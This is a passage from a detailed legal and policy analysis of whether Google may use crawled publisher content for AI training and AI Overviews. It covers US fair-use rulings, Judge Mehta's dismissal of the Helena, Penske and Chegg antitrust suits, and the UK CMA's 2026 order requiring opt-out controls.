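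Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect that question to come up very soon in other AI cases. Madigan (2026) argues the copyright owners' side in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, published on the website of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the ruling does "a disservice to fair use" and that the headnotes were too close to the law they described to deserve protection.

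A publisher suing Google would want to present AI Overviews as a ROSS-like product, trained on journalism to tell people the news. Google would reply that ROSS targeted one competitor's editorial work, while a Gemini model learns from an enormous range of text and does many things that no newspaper does. This reply is fairly strong for Gemini as a whole, but weaker for a model that the Search organisation has fine-tuned to write answers about current events.

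### Which losses count

Much of the disagreement among these judges is about which losses count under the fourth factor. The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress and registers copyrights, concluded in a pre-publication report released in May 2025 that some AI training would be fair use and some would not. In its view, research that does not lead to competing output would probably be fair. A company that copied from pirate sources to generate competing content, when it could reasonably have bought a licence, would probably lose. Courts may find the report persuasive but do not have to follow it.

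| Claimed loss | Alsup (Bartz) | Chhabria (Kadrey) | Bibas (ROSS, trial court) | Copyright Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output copies the work | Counts, but the authors did not allege it | Counts, but the authors did not show it | Did not arise | Counts |
| The model's output competes without copying | Does not count | Counts, with evidence | Counted ROSS's direct competition with Westlaw | Counts |
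| The owner loses licence fees for training | Does not count | Does not count | Counts | Counts where a licensing market exists or is likely |

The dispute over licence fees is partly about whether counting them as a loss is circular. Every unlicensed copy costs the owner the fee they would have charged for it. If that loss always counted, no use would be fair, so Alsup and Chhabria both excluded it. Bibas counted it and, according to a legal alert by Ballard Spahr (2025), held that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", even if Thomson Reuters had not sold such data.

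The circularity objection is less convincing once companies are buying and selling the licences. In 2024, Google agreed to pay Reddit for access to posts, including for AI training. A large publisher can cite such deals as evidence of what its articles are worth, but the owner of a small blog can't, because nobody is offering to license a few hundred posts.

The Copyright Office was more sceptical of grounding than of training. It considered a system that retrieves news articles to summarise or abridge them less likely to be transformative than one that supplies links. Many AI Overviews fit the first description, though Google would point out that they supply links too.

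### Pirated copies, crawled copies and refused copies

The courts disagree about how much it matters where a copy came from. In Perfect 10, Google's thumbnails came from websites that had stolen the photographs, and the Ninth Circuit did not hold this against a search engine that indexed such sites only incidentally. Alsup treated piracy as a wrong that later training could not excuse. Chhabria thought it relevant but focused on the purpose of the copying. The Copyright Office would count knowing use of pirated material against a company but would not treat it as decisive. In Google v. Oracle (2021), the Supreme Court doubted whether bad faith should matter to fair use at all.

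Permission to crawl may support Google's fair-use defence even though it is not permission to train. A page that Googlebot fetched with the owner's permission is not a pirated copy, so Google would avoid the piracy claims that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. Google's position would resemble Anthropic's position on the books Anthropic had bought.

Fair use is harder to assess for paywalled articles, which some newspapers send to Googlebot in full so that people can find them in Search. Google has that text only because the newspaper made an exception for its search crawler. A judge who considered lawful access relevant to fair use would have to decide whether access for search was also lawful access for training, which would again raise the question of consent.

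A site owner's express refusal to allow AI training probably matters less than owners would expect. In Campbell v. Acuff-Rose (1994), the rap group 2 Live Crew asked for permission to parody Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", was refused, and released the song anyway. The Supreme Court explained that a fair use needs no permission, so a refusal does not weigh against it. On that reasoning, a company's fair use defense for training on a page would be equally strong whether or not the owner had opted out.

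ROSS had also asked for a licence and been refused by Thomson Reuters, which saw it as a competitor. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, written before the appeal was decided, described Thomson Reuters' argument that ROSS had then obtained the content in bad faith. But direct competition was enough to explain the result, so the case is poor evidence that a refusal by itself makes a use unfair.

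An opt-out can still help the owner indirectly. It can rule out an implied licence like the one in Field, and it can help show that a licensing market exists. A publisher that refuses training crawlers and sells licences to AI companies has better evidence of that market than one that lets every crawler in. The Copyright Office rejected requiring owners to opt out, because copyright normally requires the user to get consent. EU law, by contrast, allows much commercial text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the right.

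None of the three training decisions involved robots.txt. Judge Stein may be the first to weigh an ignored robots.txt refusal, since Ziff Davis's infringement claims against OpenAI are still before him. In September 2026 the parties asked him to rule on fair use without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works rather than reproduce them. The publishers argue that the companies copied without a licence to make products that compete with journalism. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams 2026) described the fair use question as still unsettled in early November.

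### The copyright case against Google

Google's main US copyright case over generative AI is In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation, which writers and illustrators began in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported that Judge Lee dismissed the claims about ten of Google's models in September 2025 because the plaintiffs had not connected their works to those models. She also dismissed the claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet. Gemini was not one of the ten models, and some of the infringement claims went forward.

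The publishers Hachette and Cengage then asked to join the class action on behalf of every publisher whose content Google had used to train Gemini, according to NISO's *Cengage and Hachette File Motion to Join Class-Action Lawsuit Against Google* (2026). Google told the court that the publishers could bring their own case but should not "hijack" this one, as Weld (2026) reported in *Google Says Publishers Shouldn't 'Hijack' AI Copyright Suit*.

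At the February 2026 hearing on whether the plaintiffs could sue as classes, Google argued that it did not need individual consent to use content that people had uploaded to its services, as Courthouse News Service (2026) reported in *Authors, illustrators push for copyright owner class in case against Google AI*. It also argued that it had acquired the books and images legitimately (Miller, *Google licensing deals complicate certification of US AI-training case*, 2026). The plaintiffs answered that Google had copied millions of works without permission, and that this was a single wrong the court could judge for everyone at once.

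How Google got the books is in dispute. *In re Google Generative AI Litigation*, a case page on the site ChatGPT Is Eating the World, raises the question of why Google would have needed pirate libraries when it had the Google Books scans. If Google did train on those scans, the court would have to decide whether copies that were fair use for book search were also fair use for training. By July 2026 the court had paused discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence.

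As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a fair-use ruling in the case, or of any US court deciding whether Google may train a model on copies it first made for search. A ruling about books might not settle the question for web pages, which Google obtains with the owner's permission and which anyone can usually read for free. US lawsuits over the AI answers in Search have mainly been antitrust suits, in which publishers have argued more about Google's power over their traffic than about its right to copy.

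## The US antitrust suits: was there a bargain of content for traffic?

The publishers who have sued Google under antitrust law say they let Googlebot crawl their sites as part of a bargain, in which Google got pages for its search index and sent visitors in return. They say Google then used its search monopoly to take the pages for AI training and AI answers as well, and gave nothing more in return. Judge Mehta dismissed three such suits in 2026, finding in each that the publishers had not shown an agreement with Google. Those findings badly damaged the publishers' antitrust claims, but they also make it harder for Google to argue that publishers accepted AI training as part of a deal.

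### The exchange and two ways to attack it

Some of the evidence for a bargain comes from Google. Penske wrote that Google recognises a "fundamental fair exchange", in which publishers allow crawling and Google shows links that send people to their sites (Penske Media's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Amended Complaint* (2026)). In another suit, Helena World Chronicle v. Google, the publishers quoted a senior manager for Google News on "a balance" between what Google gains from indexing news and the traffic it gives back. Neither quotation proves an agreement, but Google evidently understood that publishers allowed crawling because they wanted visits.

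Antitrust law is about whether a company has restricted competition, and it does not enforce bargains. The publishers relied mainly on two doctrines about conditions attached to a sale.

Tying means selling one product only on condition that the buyer also takes a second one. A company with the only good printer on the market might refuse to sell it to anyone who won't also buy its paper. The plaintiff has to show that the two products are separate and that the seller forced buyers to take the second.

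Reciprocal dealing means doing business with someone only if they give you their business in return. In FTC v. Consolidated Foods (1965), which Penske cited, a large food distributor bought a maker of dehydrated onion and garlic, then pressed its suppliers to buy from that maker. The practice is coercive when one side has enough market power to get better terms than it could in a competitive market.

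Reciprocal dealing describes the publishers' complaint better than tying does, because Google wants their articles for its AI and is not selling them a second product. But the publishers in the first suit that Mehta decided had pleaded tying.

### The opt-out the government asked for

In the Justice Department's earlier case, United States v. Google, Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, where its share was 89.2%. In September 2025 he set the remedies, which included a ban on exclusive deals to make Google's search engine or Gemini the default on phones and other devices, as Kahn and Oreskovic reported in *Judge rules Google must share some search data* (2025). He also ordered Google to share some search index and user-interaction data with competitors, but did not make it sell Chrome or Android, according to JURIST.

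The government had also asked for a publisher opt-out, which would have required Google to let websites refuse AI uses of their pages without hurting their standing in Search. Eli Collins gave his testimony about Search training on opted-out pages during the hearings on these remedies. Mehta did not order the opt-out.

The likeliest explanation is that the opt-out did not fit the violation Mehta had found. Google had broken the law through contracts that made it the default search engine, and letting websites keep their pages out of Gemini would not have undone those contracts. The case for an opt-out had to be more indirect, for example that it would stop Google from extending its search advantage into AI. When the Helena publishers later asked for a similar opt-out, and for a rule that Google must get consent before training on their work, Mehta replied that antitrust remedies must be "tailored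 to fit the wrong", and he had found no wrong in that case.

Mehta was deciding how to restore competition between search engines, so his refusal of the remedy was not a finding that publishers had consented to anything. The UK's competition regulator, which has different powers, did order Google to give publishers a choice. Google and the Justice Department have both appealed in the US case and asked the appeals court to hear argument as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

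### Helena World Chronicle v. Google

The Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers sued Google and wanted to represent every US publisher of online news text whose site Google had indexed since November 2019. The Chronicle is one of three weekly newspapers in Arkansas that Andrew Bagley publishes and co-owns (Dudley (2026), in *Publishers lose Google case, for now*). Emmerich publishes 22 news websites from Mississippi. The two companies alleged that Google supplies 95% of publishers' search traffic. For Emmerich, the next two search engines were DuckDuckGo, with 0.17%, and Brave, with 0.15%.

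Google asked Mehta to dismiss the suit before either side had gathered evidence. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion*, which Mehta issued on 20 March 2026, therefore repeats many unproven allegations. One is that publishers who refuse AI training lose their place near the top of the search results. That allegation contradicts Google's statement that Google-Extended does not affect ranking.

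**The supplier theory.** The publishers first argued that Google's search monopoly had harmed them as suppliers of content for its index. A private antitrust plaintiff must have suffered "antitrust injury", which means harm of the kind antitrust law exists to prevent, in the market where competition was restricted.

Mehta treated the publishers as, at most, indirect victims. Google had restricted competition between search engines, whereas the publishers had lost profits and licence fees in a different business, news publishing. Their position resembled that of a farmer who sells wheat to several mills, one of which uses illegal contracts with bakeries to drive out the others. The farmer may also end up poorer, but courts treat the rival mills and the bakeries as the immediate victims. If the mills instead secretly agreed to pay less for wheat, the farmer would be a direct victim and could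 sue.

The rule is hard on the farmer, who can now sell to only one mill and must take its price. The publishers had similarly alleged that in a competitive market they could have bargained with other search engines for better terms. Penske later made this point central to its own case.

The publishers also described themselves as customers who bought search traffic from Google with content. Mehta objected that they could not be selling content for traffic and buying traffic at the same time. This objection seems weak, because each side of a barter both buys and sells.

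Mehta's other objection was stronger. The publishers had not described any written or oral agreement to give Google content or money in return for search referrals, and had even called themselves "unwitting suppliers". On the facts they alleged, he wrote, news sites "voluntarily make their data available in the hope" that people will click through to them. Calling themselves "unwitting" hurt the publishers here, but it could help them in a copyright case, because an owner who does not know about a use can hardly have permitted it.

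The publishers alleged in their complaint that Google tied search traffic to "news content for republishing and AI training". Mehta pointed out that Google was receiving the news content, so the publishers were describing one exchange, in which Google supplied traffic on condition that they supplied articles, rather than a purchase of two products. "Coercive or not", he wrote, this was not tying as courts understand it. He cited a leading antitrust treatise that describes such conditions as "hard bargaining".

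The publishers then claimed instead that the second product was AI Overviews. Mehta answered that AI Overviews are a feature of Search. The legal test is whether there is enough separate demand for the two things for a company to sell them separately, and he found it hard to imagine separate demand for one type of search result. He thought the publishers probably meant Gemini, which may well be a separate product, but they did not buy that from Google either.

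This part of the ruling is consistent with the Search Console switch that Google began testing three months later, which lets a site leave the AI features and stay in ordinary results. The legal test for separate products concerns what searchers want, and a publisher can have an excellent reason to keep its articles out of AI Overviews even if no searcher thinks of AI Overviews as a separate product.

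Mehta also doubted that the arrangement harmed Google's competitors, which is the main kind of harm antitrust law is meant to prevent. If a newspaper lets Google use an article for AI, Bing or DuckDuckGo can still collect it. Penske, however, argued in its own case that Google's rivals have to pay for content that Google gets for free, which gives Google a head start.

The publishers' remaining claims failed too. One alleged that Google had monopolised online news with a 66% share, but the publishers had counted every visit to Google and YouTube as a visit to a news site. Mehta called the inference "utterly fanciful", since those visits included people watching old music videos.

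### Penske's argument

Two similar suits were awaiting Mehta's decision. Chegg, an online education company, sued in February 2025, saying that Google's AI was killing its business (Morris, *Online education company Chegg sues Google*, 2025). It alleged that Google had scraped its educational material and that this allowed Gemini models to recreate it (Ars Technica report in Slashdot's *Judge Dismisses Chegg and Penske Antitrust Lawsuits Targeting Google AI Search*, 2026). Penske filed a 101-page complaint on 12 September 2025 on behalf of 14 companies in the group (PPC Land, *Penske Media files antitrust lawsuit against Google over AI content practices*).

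Penske Media argued that Google had engaged in coercive reciprocal dealing as well as tying. Its brief of February 2026 described the old arrangement as a "simple deal". Penske let Google crawl its sites for the search index, and Google sent it readers, who brought in money through advertising, subscriptions and links to shops. Penske argued that Google would now withhold those readers unless publishers also supplied content for republishing on the results page, AI training and grounding.

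Penske argued that this was coercion and not just a tough offer by comparing it with a market that had several strong search engines. In that market, a publisher could stay out of the index of any search engine that demanded free articles for AI and still get visitors from the others. Google's illegal monopoly, Penske argued, had taken that option away. Penske also pointed to AI companies without a search monopoly, some of which had paid "tens of millions" to license publishers' content. It took this as evidence that Google's price of zero reflected its power over search and not the value of the articles.

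This comparison is the best part of Penske's case. It explains why a publisher might leave Googlebot unblocked while strongly objecting to how Google uses its pages. The chief executive of People Inc., another publisher, pointed out that Google uses one crawler for search and AI, which "makes it unblockable for us". But the comparison proves less about training than about AI answers, because publishers could refuse Gemini training through Google-Extended without blocking Googlebot. When Penske sued, they had no such easy way to refuse AI Overviews or the training of Search's own models.

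Penske claimed that Google harmed it by paying nothing for the extra uses and by sending it fewer readers. It cited one study in which AI Overviews cut clicks on the top ordinary result by as much as 34.5%. It also cited estimates that 60% of all Google searches, and 83% of those with an AI Overview, end without a click. Those two estimates come from different companies, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of AI Overviews. Google may also show AI Overviews more often for searches that would have ended without a click anyway.

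### Google's answer

Google's main reply was that it had made no such bargain. When it first asked Mehta to dismiss the suits in November 2025, it argued that neither Penske nor Chegg had alleged the agreement that reciprocal dealing requires (Whitford (2025), in *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case*). According to Penske's brief, Google argued that it had not promised to deliver any search traffic, that it could not make people click on links, and that its referrals were a free service. Google said any pressure publishers felt to let it index their pages came from competition.

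Penske answered that traffic was not free, because publishers provided their content in exchange, and that Google's side of the deal was to show links that attract clicks, not to force anyone to click. Google replied in March 2026 that Penske was relying on "some unspoken, unwritten 'bargain'" (MLex's *Google files reply supporting dismissal of Penske Media's US antitrust claims* (2026)).

Google also argued that AI Overviews were an improvement to its product, according to The Fashion Law's *Google Aims to Shut Down Penske Media Lawsuit Over AI Search* (2025), and that its conduct was a lawful "refusal to deal" on the terms Penske wanted (Law360's *PENSKE MEDIA CORPORATION et al v. GOOGLE LLC et al*). US antitrust law generally lets even a monopolist decide whom to do business with. Penske said this argument missed the point, because Google was willing to deal and Penske objected to the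 condition Google attached.

After the Helena ruling, Chegg and Penske asked Mehta for oral argument, saying their cases differed from Helena "in outcome-determinative ways" (MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media seek oral argument on Google's motions to dismiss* (2026)). He refused within about a day, calling a hearing "unnecessary" for now.

### "An expectation is not an agreement"

On 30 September 2026 Mehta dismissed both suits. The publishers had shown only that they expected Google to send them traffic if they made their content available for free. Mehta said that "an expectation is not an agreement" and that what the publishers described was "simply how a general search engine works" (quoted in Bryant, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*, 2026).

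Before AI Overviews existed, the exchange of content for traffic looked more like a habit than a contract, since each side benefited from the other's conduct and could stop whenever it liked. If Google had changed its ranking system in 2015 and halved Rolling Stone's traffic, Penske could hardly have sued for breach of contract. Nor could Google have sued Penske for blocking Googlebot. In Helena, the publishers even alleged that Google had blocked access to news in certain places in response to laws there that would make it pay for news.

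The ruling is still open to a reasonable objection. Antitrust law is supposed to catch arrangements that one side imposes on the other, and these often lack the promises of an ordinary contract. The definition of coercive dealing that Penske took from an earlier appeals court decision requires only that the weaker party "acts in conformity with the reciprocal arrangement". Publishers arguably did that when they kept allowing Googlebot after AI Overviews appeared. If a monopolist can avoid the doctrine by never promising anything, it has a good reason to leave its terms vague.

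The publishers' case had problems beyond the lack of an agreement. 久遠 (2026) reported for a Japanese trade publication, in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*, that the publishers had also failed to show that Google's AI features were a separate product and had defined their markets too vaguely for the claim of attempted monopolisation. A higher court might therefore uphold much of the result even if it disagreed with Mehta about whether there was an agreement.

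Mehta did not rule on the state-law claims. Penske's was for unjust enrichment, which lets a court make someone give up a benefit that it would be unfair to keep, even without an agreement. But copyright law might also preempt that claim. In the Ziff Davis case, Judge Stein held that copyright law preempted a claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by training on articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

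### Can Google rely on a bargain it denied?

Publishers had no agreement with Google to exchange content for traffic, so they can't sue it for breaking one. Google would also struggle to argue that publishers gave it the right to train on their pages in return for traffic, because it would have to prove the bargain that it had dismissed as unspoken and unwritten. A court might hold Google to that earlier position, which won it the antitrust cases.

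An implied copyright licence does not require a bargain, because permission can be given without one. A farmer who puts up a sign inviting walkers to cross a field has no agreement with them. They owe the farmer nothing, and the farmer can take the sign down tomorrow. While the sign is up, walkers who cross the field are not trespassing, but they have no permission to pick the crops.

| Question | Agreement in the publishers' antitrust claims | Implied copyright licence |
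|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove it? | The publisher | Google |
| Must Google have committed itself to anything? | Yes, in Mehta's view | No |
| Can an owner's silence be enough? | Not on the facts the publishers alleged | Yes in Field, no in Meltwater |
| What follows if it exists? | The publisher clears one of several hurdles | Google may make the copies the licence covers |

So Mehta's rulings do not settle whether Google has a licence, because he did not have to decide whether publishers had permitted any particular use of their copyrighted work. Penske had sued under antitrust law instead of copyright law, a choice that Columbia Journalism Review called "a new tack" after authors had lost copyright cases against Anthropic and Meta.

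Google could still quote the rulings in a copyright case. Mehta wrote in Helena that publishers made their content available voluntarily, and in Penske that they had "voluntarily acceded" to a price of zero for crawling. But in Helena he also wrote that they hoped this would bring clicks on links in the search results. Training produces no such links. If a court inferred a licence from that hope, the licence would naturally cover only search display, and perhaps AI answers with prominent links.

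Penske's antitrust argument could hurt it in a copyright case. To show an agreement, it had to argue that publishers "acquiesce" in Google's AI uses because they have no choice. In a copyright case, it would want to argue that it never permitted those uses, which the same brief called "unauthorized". The two positions are compatible in everyday life, since people often put up with things they have not agreed to, but a lawyer for Google would still quote the first as evidence of permission. Losing the antitrust case may have helped Penske here, because it no longer needs to show that it was party to a deal.

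Some publishers have a written agreement with Google. According to the Helena complaint, publishers who use Publisher Center or Search Console must give Google a "perpetual, irrevocable" and royalty-free licence to use the "content submitted". If that is accurate, Google has a stronger claim to articles that a newspaper submitted in full, but the wording does not obviously cover pages that Google crawled.

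For Penske, the suit may matter more as notice to Google than for its outcome. After Parker v. Yahoo and AP v. Meltwater, a lawsuit can count as notice that an owner objects to copying. In its 101-page complaint of September 2025, Penske objected to the use of its articles for AI. Whatever Penske's robots.txt files permitted before then, Google can hardly treat them now as a sign that Penske accepts AI training.

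## The UK order that Google let publishers refuse AI uses

On 3 June 2026 the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), ordered Google to let website owners keep their pages out of AI training and AI answers without losing their place in Search. The CMA decided that owners had too little choice about these uses, but not whether Google had been entitled to use the pages this way. It did not need an agreement between Google and the publishers to make the order. Penske and the Helena publishers lost in Washington largely because they could not show one.

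### An order without a breach

The CMA acted under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The first of the Act's two steps is to decide whether a company has "strategic market status" in a digital activity, meaning substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The CMA gave Google this status in general search on 10 October 2025. When it announced the order, the CMA said the status does not imply that Google "has acted anti-competitively".

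The CMA can then impose conduct requirements, which are rules on how the company runs that activity. Each rule must be proportionate, serve an aim such as fair dealing or transparency, and belong to a type listed in the Act. The order about publishers was the CMA's first under these powers.

One of the listed types lets the CMA stop a company from making people use one of its products alongside another. The CMA relied on it to stop Google "requiring or incentivising" publishers to supply its AI as well as its search engine. This resembles the tying claim that Judge Mehta rejected because AI Overviews are a feature of Search and not a separate product. That objection would not work in the UK because the rule can also apply to two parts of the same activity, according to the Act's explanatory notes, which the CMA's *Consultation* (2026) quotes.

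Google's strategic market status covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini app or Vertex AI. The order still affects Gemini because it applies to any page that Google collects for Search, wherever Google later uses it.

### Why the CMA thought publishers had too little choice

The CMA published its proposal and most of its evidence in January 2026. It found that publishers had "no realistic option but to allow their content to be crawled" for Search. In data from 13 responses by news and press publishers, Google Search and Discover supplied 37% of online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined. The much higher figure alleged in the Helena case, 95%, was a share of search traffic only.

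A publisher could already use nosnippet to stay out of AI Overviews. The CMA found this choice inadequate, partly because of Google's own research, which Google could hardly dismiss. In a 2019 blog post calling for changes to an EU copyright directive, Google reported that showing less detail about publishers' pages cut traffic to them by 45%. Google had an interest at the time in showing how much publishers gained from extracts. The display it tested also only roughly matched what nosnippet produces, and AI answers did not exist yet, so the loss today could be larger or smaller.

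The CMA also had data from an internal Google experiment that compared randomly assigned results pages with and without an AI Overview. Clicks to publishers' sites fell when the AI Overview appeared, but the CMA redacted the size of the fall. Random assignment is a better design than comparing different kinds of searches, as some of Penske's figures did.

Publishers had trouble finding out what they would gain or lose by refusing, because Google did not tell them how often their pages appeared in AI Overviews. They could have checked by scraping the results pages, but the CMA noted that Google's terms of service forbid this. Publishers also cite those terms as evidence of a double standard.

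The case was weaker for Gemini training, because publishers could already refuse it through Google-Extended and stay in Search. On training, the CMA complained that Google had not clearly explained which products Google-Extended covered. Shaping Competition in the Digital Age, a group of academics, called the central problem "compelled consent". That phrase fits AI Overviews well, but it fits Gemini training only for publishers who did not know about Google-Extended or could not tell what it did.

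### What Google must provide

The binding text is the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. It protects "any party that makes content available on the web", so it covers a bakery's website as well as a newspaper's. Google must:

- let publishers withhold pages from AI training and from grounding, both inside and outside Search
- let them refuse grounding in Search for a directory or a single page
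- avoid penalising them in the rest of Search for refusing, for example by ranking them lower
- credit sources clearly and accurately in Search's AI answers, with a way to reach them
- explain how it uses pages and what each control covers
- report how often a publisher's pages appear in Search's AI features and how often people click on them.

The controls have to cover what Google shows to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. The ban on penalties also applies outside the UK, because the CMA thought publishers might fear that Google would rank them lower in other countries if they refused AI uses in the UK.

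Google may not knowingly pay somebody else to crawl a site that has refused, but the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* let Google use the same pages if they were obtained legally and are in an open-source dataset. Suppose the imaginary news site refuses Google-Extended but lets Common Crawl copy its flood report. Google might be able to train on the report from a dataset like C4, which it used for LaMDA. Many publishers asked the CMA to close this gap. It declined because such datasets are open to everyone and it was concerned with what Google gains from crawling for Search.

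The CMA changed several parts of its proposal after consulting publishers, Google and others. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) gives its reasons.

| Subject | January proposal | June order | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of the models behind Search's AI answers | No control | Control required, and it covers fine-tuning | Google could have used fine-tuning to get round a refusal of grounding |
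| Refusing grounding page by page | In the accompanying notes | In the order itself | Many sites mix pages they can afford to withdraw with pages they cannot |
| Credit for sources | "Sufficient" credit where a source made a "significant contribution" | Clear and accurate credit, with a way to reach the source | It is hard to tell which sources contributed significantly |
| Accuracy of AI answers | Google publishes figures | Google explains how it checks accuracy | Publishing figures for Google alone could put it at a disadvantage |

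The CMA also narrowed publishers' protection against being penalized for refusing AI uses, without explaining why. The January draft barred Google from displaying a page differently in ordinary results because its owner had refused. Under the final notes, a change breaks the rule if its purpose is to disadvantage publishers who refused. Purpose is harder to prove than effect, and Google would hold most of the evidence of its purpose.

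### Fine-tuning and content already in the models

Google's strongest objections were about fine-tuning. It told the CMA that fine-tuning teaches a model how to process information, not which facts to display, and so does not create a substitute for any website. It also said that Search uses the same fine-tuned models to interpret queries and rank pages, so a publisher who withheld pages from fine-tuning might accidentally rank worse. Google called the distinction between generative models and ranking models "a false dichotomy" and warned that it might have to build and maintain duplicate models.

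In January, the CMA accepted enough of this to leave fine-tuning out. Publishers replied that Google could then fine-tune a model on the articles they had withheld from grounding. Some also argued that their articles were valuable for fine-tuning and that a right to refuse would help them bargain.

Google later told the CMA that it could, after all, keep a publisher's pages out of the fine-tuning of models used "exclusively" to generate responses in Search's AI features if the publisher refused Google-Extended. Google did not expect to need a new control for this. The CMA concluded that the extra cost would be modest, but outsiders cannot fully check that conclusion because the CMA redacted part of its reasoning.

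Eli Collins testified in 2025 that Search could train on pages whose owners had opted out. The CMA's January paper likewise reported that Google-Extended did not let publishers refuse fine-tuning within Search, "to the extent that occurs". In June the CMA told Google that it expected the control to cover that training too. Google's help page for the Search Console switch probably reflects this change, since it sends owners to Google-Extended if they want to limit training for AI answers. Google's crawler documentation does not reflect it yet.

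The order covers the models that generate responses in Search's AI features, whether or not Google also uses them for something else. Google's assurance was narrower because of the word "exclusively". It does not cover a model that both ranks pages and helps to write answers, although the order appears to. This difference may affect models that Google actually uses, because Google had argued only a few months earlier that its models often serve several purposes.

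Google also told the CMA that it could not feasibly remove pages it had already added to the models, and the CMA did not require it to. The claim is believable because Google would have to pay to retrain the models each time more publishers refused.

A refusal therefore affects only future training. If Google fine-tunes a model on the flood report in October 2026 and the news site refuses Google-Extended in December, Google can keep using that model. The notes do not cover the case where Google then trains that model further to make a new one, which would retain some of what the old model learned from the report.

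### Separate controls and separate crawlers

Many publishers wanted to refuse training and grounding separately. Google objected that this would allow "free-riding", because publishers could stay in AI answers for the traffic while refusing the training that makes those answers possible. The CMA did not require separate controls outside Search, so a publisher that wants links from the Gemini app still has to accept Gemini training.

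Inside Search, however, the order lets a publisher refuse training but allow grounding, which is the combination Google objected to. The publisher can refuse training for Search's AI features through Google-Extended and leave grounding on in Search Console. This should keep its new articles out of training while its links still appear in AI Overviews.

PPA, the trade body for British magazine publishers, also wanted publishers to be able to choose between AI Overviews and AI Mode. The CMA thought so many options might confuse publishers and had seen no evidence that they were necessary.

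Google opposed page-level control as well. It argued that it would have to crawl pages repeatedly to keep up with owners' choices, which would burden both sides, and that users would get inconsistent answers. The CMA had seen no evidence that more crawling would be needed, and Google already honours nosnippet on individual pages. Google then confirmed it could build the control in nine months, but warned that doing so would be damaging if the industry settled on a different standard. The CMA agreed to reconsider the requirement if that happened.

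The most radical proposal was to make Google use separate crawlers for search and for AI, so that site owners could block the AI crawler in robots.txt. Guardian Media Group argued that separate crawlers would make the purpose of each visit clearer. Google called this an extreme remedy that would disrupt Search.

The CMA thought separate crawlers and better controls would work about equally well, but that separate crawlers would cost more. Googlebot made about half of all crawler visits to websites in May 2025, so a second crawler on that scale would add a small cost for each of a very large number of sites. Separate crawlers would also not stop Google from passing pages between teams internally, the CMA noted, so the CMA would still have to monitor Google's systems.

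This is a good reason to doubt that separate crawlers would solve the problem completely. But a blocked crawler leaves no new copy to misuse, and publishers would see any visits it made in their server logs, whereas a breach of Google-Extended would not appear there. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised the CMA to concentrate on uses that publishers can observe and to closely supervise any controls over training and grounding, which publishers cannot observe.

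Several publishers and trade groups asked for an independent audit at the start. Google called a compulsory audit inefficient and disproportionate. The CMA decided to rely on Google's own reports, but it can investigate or bring in outside experts later.

### Since June 2026

The order gave Google until 3 December 2026 to comply with most requirements and until 3 March 2027 to provide page-level control. Google acted on some requirements early. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google would offer its new controls globally, and the Search Console switch was available worldwide by the end of August.

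Google was slower to provide data. Its first reports on AI features in Search Console left out click figures, which the order requires. The search consultant Barry Adams called the omission "quite telling" in SISTRIX's *Google must report AI search data in UK*. On 24 November, nine days before the main deadline, Google published its separate page on Google-Extended. Google did not mention the CMA when it gave its reason for the page, but the order required a clearer explanation of the control.

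Publishers that refuse AI features may already be giving up more than they used to. Top Stories is the row of news articles that Search shows for topics in the news. In July, Southern (2026) reported in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Top Stories Spot* that Google was putting Top Stories carousels inside AI Overviews. A newspaper that uses the switch to leave AI Overviews might therefore lose a Top Stories place it used to get in ordinary results.

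The order may not prevent this, because it bans penalties only in "general search outside of search generative AI features". If a carousel inside an AI Overview counts as part of the AI Overview, Google could argue that a publisher who left AI Overviews also left the carousel. The CMA could reply that Google must not do anything to "frustrate the effectiveness of the controls". The CMA's *Fair ranking CR final decision*, also from June, requires Google to rank results by objective criteria, including in AI features, but this mainly protects publishers who stay in those features.

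Some publishers told the CMA during the consultation that they might not feel able to refuse AI Overviews because the feature was so prominent. Guardian Media Group complained that Google was giving ordinary search less space on its home page while promoting AI Overviews. The order does not currently require Google to pay anyone, but the CMA has promised to watch the effects and, if necessary, to work on "a fair exchange of value", which could include payment terms.

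Google can pay publishers not to refuse AI uses. Under the CMA's notes, Google may negotiate with a publisher over how the publisher uses the controls, so a licensing deal could include a promise to leave AI uses switched on. The CMA wants the order to lead to more deals and will treat them as a sign that publishers have gained bargaining power. A publisher that signed such a deal would have agreed to AI uses in writing and been paid for it, which is far better evidence of consent than a robots.txt file. But if it signed because it feared losing Top Stories, its written consent would have much the same problem as consent inferred from robots.txt.

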